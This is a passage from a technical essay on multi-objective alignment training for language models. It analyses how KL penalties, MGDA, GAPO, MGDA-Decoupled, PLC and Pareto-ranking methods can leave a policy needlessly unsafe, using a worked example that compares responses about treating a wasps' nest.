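Tuning the algorithms to remove more resistant solutions mostly made them lose more of the ends too. For the NSGA-II variant, a mixture with 0.1% of the average left many resistant solutions, and a 20% mixture removed them along with the ends. MOEA/D-PBI, which solves many single-objective problems at once, kept more of both at higher penalty settings. Wang's group conclude that algorithms can hardly distinguish resistant solutions from the ends. Only SMS-EMOA largely avoided the problem, but it ran too slowly for problems with five or more objectives.

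Whether losing the ends is a fault depends on what the decision-maker wants. Wang's group argue that an end can be the best choice for someone who cares mainly about one objective. *The Cone epsilon-Dominance* (2020) likewise treats it as a weakness of relaxed dominance rules that they lose segments where a small gain in one objective requires a large loss in another. For an assistant, however, a rule that discards E along with A does what most developers would want. But discarding such points would be a mistake if the steep objective were safety and the last 0.02 of it represented a rare catastrophe.

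### The KL penalty turns a tie into a steep trade

In language-model training, a KL penalty, the charge for moving away from a reference model, can remove exact ties altogether. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, include one in every objective:

Jᵢ(π) − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The average score is linear in the policy's probabilities. The divergence is strictly convex because its second derivatives are all positive, as *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) shows. Each penalised objective is therefore strictly concave, so an even mixture of two different policies has a higher value than the average of their values.

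With strictly concave objectives, every weakly Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) states the general result, and *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) proves it by taking a midpoint. Suppose π′ dominates π. On each objective, the average of their values is at least π's, and by strict concavity the even mixture of the two policies is strictly above that average. The mixture is therefore better than π on every objective, so π isn't weakly Pareto-optimal.

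Suppose the reference model gives each of the four original responses a quarter of the time and β is 0.1. A policy that always recommends petrol incurs a penalty of 0.139, so its penalised objectives are 0.861 for helpfulness and −0.139 for safety. A policy that recommends petrol half the time and the spray half the time incurs half that penalty and scores higher on both objectives, with 0.931 for helpfulness and 0.381 for safety.

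*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the penalty only to the helpfulness objective, which is enough to rule out a needless loss of safety in a weakly optimal policy. If π′ is safer than π and no worse on penalised helpfulness, the midpoint between them is strictly better than π on both objectives, so π is not weakly optimal. A weakly optimal policy can then fail to be Pareto-optimal only if it already has the highest possible safety score.

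The penalty does much less for behaviour than this result suggests. Suppose training maximises

helpfulness + c × safety − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref )

with the same uniform reference and β = 0.1. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives the form of the best policy, in which the probability of each response y is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp( (helpfulness + c × safety) / β ).

With no weight on safety, A and B each get about half the probability and C and D get almost none, so the policy recommends petrol about half the time. This policy is the only optimum, so no other policy dominates it on penalised helpfulness and safety. Without the penalty, it isn't even weakly Pareto-optimal, because always giving B is slightly more helpful and twice as safe.

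A small safety weight c changes the result a great deal. B has 71% of the probability at c = 0.1 and about 99% at c = 0.5. These figures assume a single penalty of 0.1 for the whole objective. If each of the two objectives has its own penalty, as in Tan and Li's version, the penalties add up to 0.1 × (1 + c), and B has 69% of the probability at c = 0.1 and 94% at c = 0.5.

The penalty hardly distinguishes the tie from the steep trade. If we add E and keep the reference uniform, E gets 38% of the probability and A and B get 31% each when the safety weight c is 0. At c = 0.1, B gets 53%, E 26% and A 21%. B becomes more probable than E once c passes 1/45. A plain weighted sum switches from E to B at the same point, but with the penalty the probabilities change gradually.

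A different reference model can make the same safety weight much less effective. Suppose it recommends petrol 99 times for each time it recommends the spray. With no safety weight, training does not change that ratio, as in the MOPO example. For the trained model to recommend both equally often, the safety weight must be about 0.51 when β is 0.1, or 0.051 when β is 0.01.

Many recent training runs don't use the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale runs that trained successfully without it, including one that removed it from a GRPO-style method. Without the penalty, the objectives are linear again, and A and B tie exactly when safety has no weight.

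### How much safety a small weight gains

The first gains in safety barely reduce the penalised helpfulness objective L, which is helpfulness minus the KL penalty. Let π₀ be the best policy with no safety weight and π_c the best with a small weight c. By the formula above, π_c is π₀ with each response's probability multiplied by exp( c × safety / β ) and rescaled.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) shows that a small KL-regularised step changes an objective in proportion to its covariance with the score that drives the step. Here the added score is c times safety, so the gain in safety is

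safety gained ≈ (c / β) · V,

where V is the variance of the safety score among π₀'s responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

To find the cost, we can use an identity from *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026). Any policy's shortfall from the best penalised objective is exactly β times its divergence from the best policy. For a small change of this kind, the divergence is about ½ (c / β)² V, so

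L lost ≈ c² V / (2β).

Dividing the first result by the second gives

safety gained ÷ L lost ≈ 2 / c.

Both β and V cancel, and the loss in L that training accepts for each extra unit of safety shows why. When the weight is t, training accepts a loss of up to t. As the weight rises from 0 to c, this limit also rises from 0 to c, so the average loss per unit of safety is about c/2.

The table compares the approximation with exact values for the four original responses, a uniform reference and β = 0.1.

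| Safety weight c | Share of B | Safety gained | L lost | Gained per unit lost | 2/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% | 0.020 | 0.0001 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 0.190 | 0.0092 | 20.7 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.440 | 0.063 | 7.0 | 4 |

The approximation is poor at c = 0.5, because B already has nearly all the probability, which leaves little safety to gain. The ratio cannot be below 1/c, because π₀ would then have a higher total than π_c.

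As c approaches zero, 2/c grows without limit, so π₀ is Pareto-optimal but not properly efficient whenever its responses to the same prompt differ in safety. Without the penalty, every Pareto-optimal policy was properly efficient, and the policies that lost safety needlessly were on the weak boundary. The penalty removes the weak boundary at the helpful end, so the same neglect of safety becomes an infinitely steep trade.

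Almost none of the drop in L comes from lost helpfulness. At c = 0.1, L falls by 0.0092, but the average helpfulness score falls by only 0.0002. The rest of the drop is the penalty for moving further from the reference model, which matters only if staying close to that model is valuable in itself.

### Testing a trained policy

A developer can check a policy by raising the safety weight slightly, retraining, and measuring the change in both scores. The size of the new weight depends on the most safety the developer would give up for one unit of helpfulness. If that is 10 units, the safety weight should be at least a tenth of the helpfulness weight. A much smaller increase can miss the problem. For example, without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives E doesn't change when c rises from 0 to 0.01, but switches to B at 0.1.

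If safety rises and helpfulness stays the same, the original policy was giving up safety without gaining any helpfulness. If safety rises and helpfulness falls, the ratio of the two changes is the exchange rate. Compared with the original policy, always giving A raises safety by 0.9 and leaves helpfulness unchanged, while always giving E raises safety by 0.9 and lowers helpfulness by 0.02.

Telling these two results apart takes a lot of data. If individual helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the developer needs about 1,800 independent responses from each policy to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.01. A few dozen responses from each would make the gain in safety obvious. Anyone who would refuse to trade at a rate of 45 can replace either policy without knowing which case applies.

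With a KL penalty, the developer should compare the plain helpfulness scores as well as the penalised objective. When c rises from 0 to 0.1, the ratio of safety gained to penalised objective lost should be about 20 for any policy, by the formula, so that ratio isn't a sign of unusual waste. The amount of safety gained is more informative, because it depends on how much the policy's responses differ in safety. The developer should also keep the weight on helpfulness and the penalty β fixed. Moving from weights of (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) makes the penalty about 11% stronger relative to helpfulness, which changes the policy separately from the added weight on safety.

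Some researchers have varied the safety weight in this way, though usually to find a good balance. *BSO* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model at several strengths of a safety penalty. A weak penalty left unsafe responses, a moderate one gave the best balance, and a strong one reduced the helpfulness reward. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) used five weights from 0.2 to 0.8 on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. For an exact weighted-sum optimum, a safety weight of 0.2 limits the exchange rate to four, so a sweep over this range would miss the steepest trades.

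*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* avoids retraining by sampling several responses, keeping the one with the best combination of reward and harm, and repeating this at different safety weights. Raising the weight beyond what just met the safety limit reduced helpfulness more than necessary. This first check takes little compute, but it can only choose among responses the model already gives, so it may miss B if the model almost never produces it.

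The test can also reveal a training failure when the original safety weight was positive. Suppose the developer raises the weight from c₀ to c₁ and both runs reach their optimum. Each policy must then have the higher total under its own weight, which implies

1/c₁ ≤ safety gained ÷ L lost ≤ 1/c₀.

With weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the ratio of safety gained to L lost should be between 5 and 10. If it is 30, or if safety rises with no loss in L, the first run stopped short of its optimum, so the weight on safety wasn't the only problem. Retraining at the old weight too shows how much of the improvement comes from the extra training alone.

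## Where do gradient methods that balance several objectives stop?

A developer who trains on a weighted sum has to choose the weights in advance. Some newer methods instead recompute the weights at every training step to find a change to the model that improves all the scores together, and stop when no such change exists. This stopping condition is close to weak Pareto optimality, so these methods can stop when safety could still be improved without reducing helpfulness.

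### Pareto-stationary points

Let θ be the model's parameters and gᵢ the gradient of score i, which points in the direction that raises this score fastest. A small step in direction d changes score i in proportion to gᵢ · d. The point θ is Pareto-stationary if no small step improves every score to first order, that is, if there is no d with

gᵢ · d > 0 for every i.

Every weakly Pareto-optimal point θ is Pareto-stationary if the scores are smooth and θ is an interior point, where small steps in all directions are allowed. If θ weren't stationary, some direction d would improve every score to first order. A short enough step along d would then make every score strictly higher, so θ wouldn't be weakly optimal. This argument compares θ only with nearby points, so points that are weakly optimal only among their neighbours are also stationary, as *Multiobjective Balanced Gradient Flow* (2025)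 notes.

*Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent condition. A point is Pareto-stationary exactly when some weights λᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, make the gradients cancel:

λ₁g₁ + … + λ_m g_m = 0.

Some of these weights may be zero. If one score's gradient is zero, all the weight can go on that score, and the point is stationary even if the other scores could still rise steeply.

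### When a stationary policy is weakly optimal

The converse holds if every score is a concave function of the parameters. The weighted sum with weights λᵢ is then concave and has zero gradient at θ, so θ maximises it. Any maximiser of a weighted sum without negative weights is weakly Pareto-optimal. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, add that strict concavity makes θ Pareto-optimal. Chen and colleagues note that θ is also Pareto-optimal if every score has a positive weight.

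A tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every response to every prompt, nearly meets these conditions. If the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the average scores are linear, so the converse holds as long as we consider only steps that keep the probabilities valid. More often the parameters are logits, numbers that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The scores aren't concave in the logits, but the converse still holds if every response has positive probability. With a single prompt, the gradient of score i on the logit of response y is

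π(y) × ( rᵢ(y) − Jᵢ(π) ).

If the weighted gradients cancel, every response has the same weighted reward, so no policy can do better on that weighted sum. For tasks with many steps, *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) cites a proof that gradient training on a single reward finds the best tabular policy under either choice of parameters. The result also applies to a weighted sum with fixed weights, since that sum is a single reward.

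Without the condition on probabilities, training can stop at a policy that another policy beats on both scores. In the wasps' nest example, suppose a policy recommends petrol (A) half the time, refuses (D) half the time and never gives the other two responses. The helpfulness gradient is +0.25 on A's logit and −0.25 on D's, and the safety gradient is the reverse, so equal weights cancel them. The policy is stationary at (0.5, 0.5), although the spray instructions (B) beat it on both scores. A softmax policy can't give B a probability of exactly zero, but if that probability is one in a million, the shortest weighted average of the two gradients is less than a millionth long, and training has practically stopped.

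Neural networks add another difficulty, because all prompts share the same parameters and the scores can have many local peaks. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, show the effect of local optima on a problem with two losses. The primary loss has two local minima, only one of which also minimises the secondary loss. From three starting points, a weighted sum and four methods that balance gradients all stopped where the secondary loss was still above zero. A fixed weighted sum can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, though it won't stop just because one gradient is zero while another isn't.

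### The multiple-gradient descent algorithm

Jean-Antoine Désidéri published the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) in 2012. At each step it looks for the direction that does most for the score that gains least, with a charge for long steps:

maximise over d: min over i of ( gᵢ · d ) − ½‖d‖².

The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest weighted average, so we can replace the minimum over scores with a minimum over weights. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) then uses minimax duality to swap the order of the two optimisations. For fixed weights, the best direction is the weighted average of the gradients, and its value is half the square of that average's length. MGDA therefore chooses the weights that make the average as short as possible and steps along

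v = λ₁g₁ + … + λ_m g_m.

This step never lowers a score to first order. Since v is the shortest average, moving from v towards any gᵢ can't make it shorter, which implies

gᵢ · v ≥ ‖v‖².

MGDA steps along v, the shortest weighted average of the scores' gradients. If v isn't zero, a small enough step raises every score. The scores with positive weight in v rise at the same initial rate, because their gradients all have the same dot product with v. If v is zero, the weighted gradients cancel and the point is Pareto-stationary, so MGDA stops.

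With two scores, the weight on the first is

λ₁ = ( ‖g₂‖² − g₁ · g₂ ) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. If the gradients are equal, any weights give the same step.

Suppose training starts from a policy that gives each of the four responses a quarter of the time. MGDA puts about 49% of the weight on helpfulness and 51% on safety. Its first step raises B's logit by 0.074, lowers A's by 0.041 and D's by 0.035, and leaves C's almost unchanged, so MGDA begins by making the spray more likely.

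Hu and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods approaches stationarity at a rate of order 1/√T after T steps, provided each step is a weighted average of the gradients and doesn't conflict with any of them. The proof guarantees only stationarity, and so does the convergence theorem in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), whose method ranks responses by dominance.

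### A policy that is half petrol

Now suppose the policy recommends petrol half the time and the spray half the time, with only these two responses available. Both have a helpfulness of 1, so the helpfulness gradient is zero. Average safety is 0.45, which makes the safety gradient

- 0.5 × (0 − 0.45) = −0.225 on petrol's logit;
- 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.45) = +0.225 on the spray's logit.

The formula gives helpfulness a weight of 1, so the average gradient is zero and MGDA stops. Training on a weighted sum with 10% of the weight on safety would take a step of −0.0225 and +0.0225 and keep moving towards the spray.

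MGDA also stops when the split is uneven, for example if the policy recommends petrol 99% of the time. It stops too if the policy mixes bare refusals with the cautious response C, where the safety gradient is zero instead. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) states that, in general, MGDA stops whenever one objective has converged.

Adding a KL penalty to each score doesn't solve this, because the policy with the highest penalised helpfulness has a zero gradient on that objective. With the uniform reference and β = 0.1 from the previous section, that policy recommends petrol about half the time, and MGDA would stop there too.

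### When the smallest gradient controls the step

Real reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so a gradient is rarely zero. MGDA can still neglect safety when the helpfulness gradient is small but not zero.

Suppose the policy recommends petrol 70% of the time, gives the spray instructions 29% of the time and refuses 1% of the time. It scores 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.271 for safety. The safety gradient is about 21 times as long as the helpfulness gradient, so the shortest weighted average of the two puts 98.6% of the weight on helpfulness.

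Both weights stay positive throughout, so with very small steps both scores rise by the same amount. Helpfulness can rise by only 0.01 before reaching its maximum, so safety also rises by only 0.01, and training ends near (1, 0.281). A weighted sum with equal weights would lead to the spray at (1, 0.9).

Gradient methods are therefore most likely to neglect safety when safety training starts from a model that is already very helpful. When training started from equal probabilities, the model had much more helpfulness left to gain, and the safety gradient had about as much influence as the helpfulness gradient.

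### GaussianPSL's account

In *GaussianPSL*, Dinh and Huynh (2026) describe a similar problem in Pareto set learning, where one network learns to produce a different solution for each set of preferences. They argue that any gradient method that stops at Pareto-stationary points converges, at best, to weakly Pareto-optimal solutions. The learned set may therefore include dominated solutions.

They explain that a dominating solution may be too far away for the local gradients to reveal it. That can happen on an irregular surface, but it doesn't explain the failure under the convexity conditions they use. If the scores are concave and one solution dominates another, every point on the straight line between them is at least as good as the worse solution and strictly better on at least one score. The gradients at the worse solution therefore reveal the improvement. MGDA can still stop there because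 it moves only when every score improves. A gradient method with fixed positive weights would not stop there, so their conclusion is too strong for such methods.

In their worked example, the Pareto front has two separate parts, and training that starts near one never finds the other. The solutions it finds are still on the front, so none can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another, but the developer misses some good trade-offs.

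Their method divides the space of solutions into overlapping ellipsoids, each with its own small model. During training, it copies or splits ellipsoids that fit badly and discards those that contribute little. They tested it with 30 random seeds on seven engineering and synthetic problems. On ZDT3, whose front has gaps, it reduced the average distance from the true front to the nearest solution found from 0.502 to 0.053 with Tchebycheff scalarization and from 0.566 to 0.065 with a weighted sum. On DTLZ5, the ordinary method did about as well.

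These results show better coverage of the front. They can't show whether the method removes dominated solutions, because adding a dominated solution to a set never increases this distance or reduces the set's hypervolume, which was the other measure used. None of the tests involved language models.

### GAPO

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, apply MGDA to language models and try to correct the influence of small gradients. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by a power of its own length before choosing the weights:

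gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ, with p = 1 or p = 2.

They prove that scores with positive weight then rise in proportion to ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ. For the policy that recommends petrol 70% of the time, safety would at first rise 21 times as fast as helpfulness with p = 1, and about 450 times as fast with p = 2. This largely removes the neglect of safety.

If the helpfulness gradient is exactly zero, the rescaling divides by zero. With p = 1, the rescaled gradient still has length 1 as the original shrinks towards zero, so it no longer makes the step vanish. With p = 2, the rescaled gradient becomes very long, and nearly all the weight moves to safety.

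The paper's abstract describes GAPO as converging towards a Pareto-optimal solution, but the theorem shows only that the step improves every score whenever the policy isn't Pareto-stationary. A policy that is half petrol and half spray is Pareto-stationary, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If non-zero gradients can cancel, they can still cancel after rescaling, but with different weights. To save memory, Li and colleagues also compute the gradients only for the network's last layer, so the method can miss a step in another layer that would improve both scores.

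They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 83,000 preference judgements, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table gives average scores on that dataset's test prompts, where higher is better.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
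| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both scores, so by these measurements the MGDA policy wasn't even weakly Pareto-optimal. The same was true on prompts from Anthropic's dataset. MGDA scored 10.90 for helpfulness and 8.22 for harmlessness there, while GAPO with p = 1 scored 12.56 and 9.82. The results fit the theory that a small gradient holds MGDA back. But every run lasted two epochs, whether or not it had reached a stationary point, so MGDA may simply have been slower.

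Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the safety limit, so the weight on harmlessness fell quickly. Safe RLHF's update rule is expected to weaken the incentive for harmlessness in this way.

When GPT-4o judged the responses, GAPO did much better with p = 1 than with p = 2, although the reward models had rated the two versions similarly. The evaluation used 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for harmlessness.

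A variant, P-GAPO, lets the developer fix positive weights on the unit-length gradients. It usually beat a weighted sum of rewards when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods gave better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups.

### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, use direct preference optimisation. Each objective has its own dataset and a loss Lᵢ to minimise. Their method chooses weights cᵢ that minimise the length of

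c₁∇L₁/L₁ + … + c_m∇L_m/L_m

and then applies the same weights to the ordinary gradients ∇Lᵢ. Dividing by the loss gives more weight to objectives whose loss is large compared with their gradient. The researchers treat that ratio as a rough measure of how far an objective is from its optimum.

The paper illustrates MGDA-Decoupled on a problem with two parameters. The first loss is zero anywhere on a circle, and the second is zero at a single point on that circle. Plain MGDA reached the circle and stalled because the gradient of the first loss had almost vanished. There, the first loss was as low as possible but the second was needlessly high, as with the policy that is half petrol. MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for the same method with unit-length gradients and 1,201 for equal fixed weights.

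This success depends on the first loss having a minimum of zero. Near the circle, that loss shrinks faster than its gradient, so the ratio of gradient to loss grows and the weight moves to the other objective. Preference losses usually can't reach zero, because people disagree about which response is better. If the helpfulness loss has a minimum of 0.5, its gradient falls to zero there while the loss stays at 0.5. MGDA-Decoupled then puts all the weight on helpfulness and stops, just as MGDA does.

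Separating the choice of weights from the update also loses MGDA's guarantee that every objective improves. Suppose two gradients have equal length and point 120 degrees apart, and their losses are 0.5 and 1. The method gives them weights of 2/7 and 5/7, and the resulting step raises the first loss. The main text has no convergence theorem, so there is no guarantee that the method reaches a stationary point or avoids a needless loss.

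The researchers trained Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, which rates responses for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the highest-rated responses in the dataset. MGDA-Decoupled raised Gemma's overall net win rate, the share of wins minus the share of losses, by 2.3 points, and it was the only method with a statistically significant gain. On Qwen it gained 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the version with unit-length gradients.

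It also beat equal fixed weights on all four objectives for both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The significance tests compared each method with the starting model rather than with equal weights. Harmlessness wasn't one of the objectives. The researchers expect larger benefits where objectives conflict more.

### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

*Beyond Compromise*, by Tan and colleagues, argues that methods like MGDA get stuck because they never let one score fall temporarily. Its method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), starts from a weighted sum with fixed weights. For each score it estimates the advantage Aᵢ, which is how much better a choice is than the policy's average. If one advantage is negative but the weighted advantages of the other scores add up to S, which is zero or more, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by

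2 / ( 1 + exp( S / τ ) ).

The temperature τ controls how lenient the method is. The multiplier is 1 when S is zero and approaches 0 when S is much larger than τ.

PLC doesn't stall at the policy that chooses petrol half the time. Petrol has a helpfulness advantage of 0 and a safety advantage of −0.45, so the multiplier is 1 and the full safety penalty applies. Training moves the policy towards the spray, as it would with an ordinary weighted sum.

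But PLC can encourage petrol earlier in training. Suppose the policy nearly always gives the cautious response C and the weights are equal.

| Response | Helpfulness advantage | Safety advantage | Weighted sum | PLC, τ = 0.5 | PLC, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, petrol | 0.7 | −1 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| B, spray | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

PLC makes petrol more likely, whereas the weighted sum makes it less likely. At the lower temperature, PLC reinforces petrol almost as much as the spray. The safety penalty returns as average helpfulness approaches 1, because petrol then has little helpfulness advantage. A PLC run that ends before then could leave the model more dangerous than a weighted sum would.

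Tan and colleagues prove that PLC can keep moving where the gradients of a weighted sum cancel, and that this helps if the weighted sum curves upwards in the direction PLC moves. They also prove that PLC's gradient eventually approaches zero, but they assume that the advantages shrink to zero near the end of training. This assumption fails for a policy that still mixes B and C, because each response keeps an advantage on one score.

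If the assumption holds, the multipliers return to 1 and PLC ends at a stationary point of a weighted sum. If the weights are positive, that point can't be one where the helpfulness gradient is zero and the safety gradient isn't. In a neural network, it may still be only a local optimum, with another policy scoring higher on both helpfulness and safety.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's data. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 500 responses from each model a score out of 10. PLC averaged 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, GAPO averaged 5.18 and 8.87, and Rewarded Soups averaged 4.03 and 8.33. Given the spread of individual scores, the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain PLC's lead over GAPO, but differences between training runs might.

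A test of five temperatures suggests that the results vary a lot. The humour and helpfulness scores added up to 2.72 at τ = 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. The paper lists 0.5 as its standard setting, which had the lowest sum of the five.

### Setting a minimum weight

A simple change would keep MGDA from giving safety zero weight. The developer could require every weight to be at least δ and let the algorithm find the shortest weighted average of the gradients within that limit. With δ = 0.1, the step for the policy that is half petrol and half spray would be a tenth of the safety gradient. For the policy that recommends petrol 70% of the time, safety would at first rise about 44 times as fast as under plain MGDA, and helpfulness would still rise.

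With two scores, this is the same as running MGDA on

(1 − δ) × helpfulness + δ × safety, and (1 − δ) × safety + δ × helpfulness.

Ikeda's and Ishibuchi's groups used mixtures of this kind to remove dominance-resistant solutions from evolutionary search. When MGDA is run on the mixed scores, its guarantee applies to those scores, so a step may lower one of the original scores. If the algorithm stops at a tabular policy that gives every response positive probability, that policy is Pareto-optimal. With δ = 0.1, no alternative to that policy could gain more than nine units of one score for each unit lost on the other.

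Varam and AlHajri instead treat one objective as primary. Their method follows the primary gradient as closely as possible while making at least a chosen fraction of the maximum progress on every other objective. With helpfulness as the primary objective and any positive fraction, it would also move from petrol towards the spray. If the cautious response were available, it would keep moving from any mixture of the two towards the cautious response, giving up 0.7 of helpfulness for 0.1 of safety. A minimum weight of 0.1 on safety doesn't force that trade, because a weighted sum is higher for the cautious response only when safety has more than 87.5% of the weight.

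## Does the evolutionary problem carry over to gradient-based training?

An evolutionary algorithm that selects by dominance can remove a needlessly unsafe solution only after it finds another that dominates it. Training on a weighted sum with fixed positive weights doesn't need to find a dominating solution, so it avoids dominance resistance. But this training can still be very slow when the safer response is rare, and dominance resistance arises more directly when a training method ranks responses by dominance.

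### Selection and gradients near the boundary

In Ikeda's problem with two variables, the resistant point (8, 40) has values of 64, 144 and 1,600, where lower is better. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the unweighted total of the three values leads to (8.8, 32), with values of about 77, 125 and 1,024. The new point doesn't dominate the old one, because its first value is worse, so dominance gives no reason to replace (8, 40). But the step lowers the total from 1,808 to about 1,227, and training on the total requires no other improvement.

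Being close to the weak boundary doesn't weaken the gradient either. A policy that recommends petrol (A) and the spray (B) half the time each is on the boundary, so its degree of dominance resistance (the reciprocal of the chance that a randomly drawn policy dominates it) is infinite. If the policy refuses one time in a hundred and splits the rest evenly, the degree drops to about 104, but the safety gradient on the spray's logit only falls from 0.225 to 0.220.

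A response can also make petrol less likely without dominating it. With equal weights, the cautious response C totals 0.65 and petrol totals 0.5, so training on a group of only these two lowers petrol's probability. Under selection by dominance, C can never remove A, because C is less helpful.

### When the safer response is rare

The gradient is usually estimated from responses that the policy itself writes, so a good response has little effect if the policy almost never writes it. Suppose the policy recommends petrol 99.9% of the time and the spray 0.1% of the time. The chance that a group of eight responses includes the spray is

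1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%.

In the other groups all eight responses score the same, so every advantage is zero. The exact safety gradient on the spray's logit is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.9, or about 0.0009, which is 250 times smaller than at an even split. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which gives a lone spray response a large advantage and reduces the factor of 250 to about 175.

With very small steps along the exact gradient, the probability of recommending the spray takes about 76 times as long to rise from 0.1% to 50% as from 50% to 90%. Reaching 50% from 0.01% takes about ten times as long as from 0.1%. A training run could easily end before the probability rises much and leave a policy that nearly always recommends petrol, even though the spray has the highest weighted sum.

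This resembles dominance resistance as Zheng and colleagues define it, since both depend on how rarely a better alternative is sampled. Here the spray dominates petrol but makes up only one response in a thousand, so by analogy petrol's degree of dominance resistance is 1,000. But Zheng and colleagues' calculation samples uniformly from a fixed region, whereas training samples from the policy. Each update that favours the spray makes it more common, and the degree falls to 2 when the policy produces the two responses equally often.

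The difficulty is also not specific to the weak boundary. A policy that gives C 99.9% of the time and B otherwise has the same trouble finding B, even though C is Pareto-optimal.

A programming experiment in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* shows how much the rarity of correct programs can matter. A small policy fills in three branches of a program that must print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. One version of GRPO rewards only programs that pass on all sixty test inputs, so the policy learns nothing until it happens to write a correct one. The researchers varied the largest divisor the policy could choose, and counted a run as successful if the chance of writing a correct program reached 90% within 512,000 attempts.

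| Largest divisor | Correct programs expected in 512,000 random attempts | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.8 | 5 of 5 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 3 of 5 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0 of 5 |

The correct programs and their reward are the same in every row, but they become harder to find by chance.

### Ranking responses by dominance

ParetoPO, the method in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, uses dominance inside the training algorithm. Its first stage trains on a weighted sum, with a smoothed version of the hypervolume multiplier described earlier. The second stage replaces the weighted sum with ranks:

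1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, eight in the experiments, and each receives a score on every objective.
2. The algorithm sorts the responses into ranks by dominance, as NSGA-II does, with the undominated ones in rank 1.
3. Within each rank, the algorithm rescales the weighted sums so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If they are all equal, each becomes 0.5.
4. Each response receives the advantage

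number of ranks − rank + 1 + s × (rescaled sum − 0.5)

where s is a scaling factor of at most 1. GRPO then uses these advantages to update the policy. Because s is at most 1, a response never gets a higher advantage than one in a better rank.

Suppose a group contains the four original responses and E, which gives the petrol instructions with a shopping list. With equal weights and s = 1, the advantages before any centring are:

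| Response | Helpfulness, safety | Weighted sum | Rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, petrol | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| B, spray | 1, 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 2.5 |
| C, cautious and partial | 0.3, 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.8 |
| D, bare refusal | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| E, petrol with a shopping list | 1.02, 0 | 0.51 | 1 | 1.5 |

The weighted sum gives E almost the same score as A, which is just as dangerous. The ranking puts E much closer to C, because no other response in the group is as helpful. If GRPO then subtracts the group average, E ends up at −0.06. With s = 0.5, the value used in the paper, E ends up at +0.17, so training on this group would make E more likely.

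The paper tested only accuracy and tool use, so applying the formula to safety is an inference. *SPA* (2025), which gives harmlessness priority over helpfulness, comes closer to this use. It argues that preference pairs on the two measures implicitly encode dominance.

Under this ranking, adding a response to the group can also reverse the order of two others. Suppose G gives the spray instructions but leaves out the protective clothing, and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety. In a group of A, C, D, E and G, both G and E (petrol with a shopping list) are in rank 1, and G gets the higher advantage because its weighted sum is higher. If B, the best response, joins the group, it dominates G but not E. G then drops to rank 2, and with s = 0.5 its advantage is 2.25, compared with 2.75 for E.

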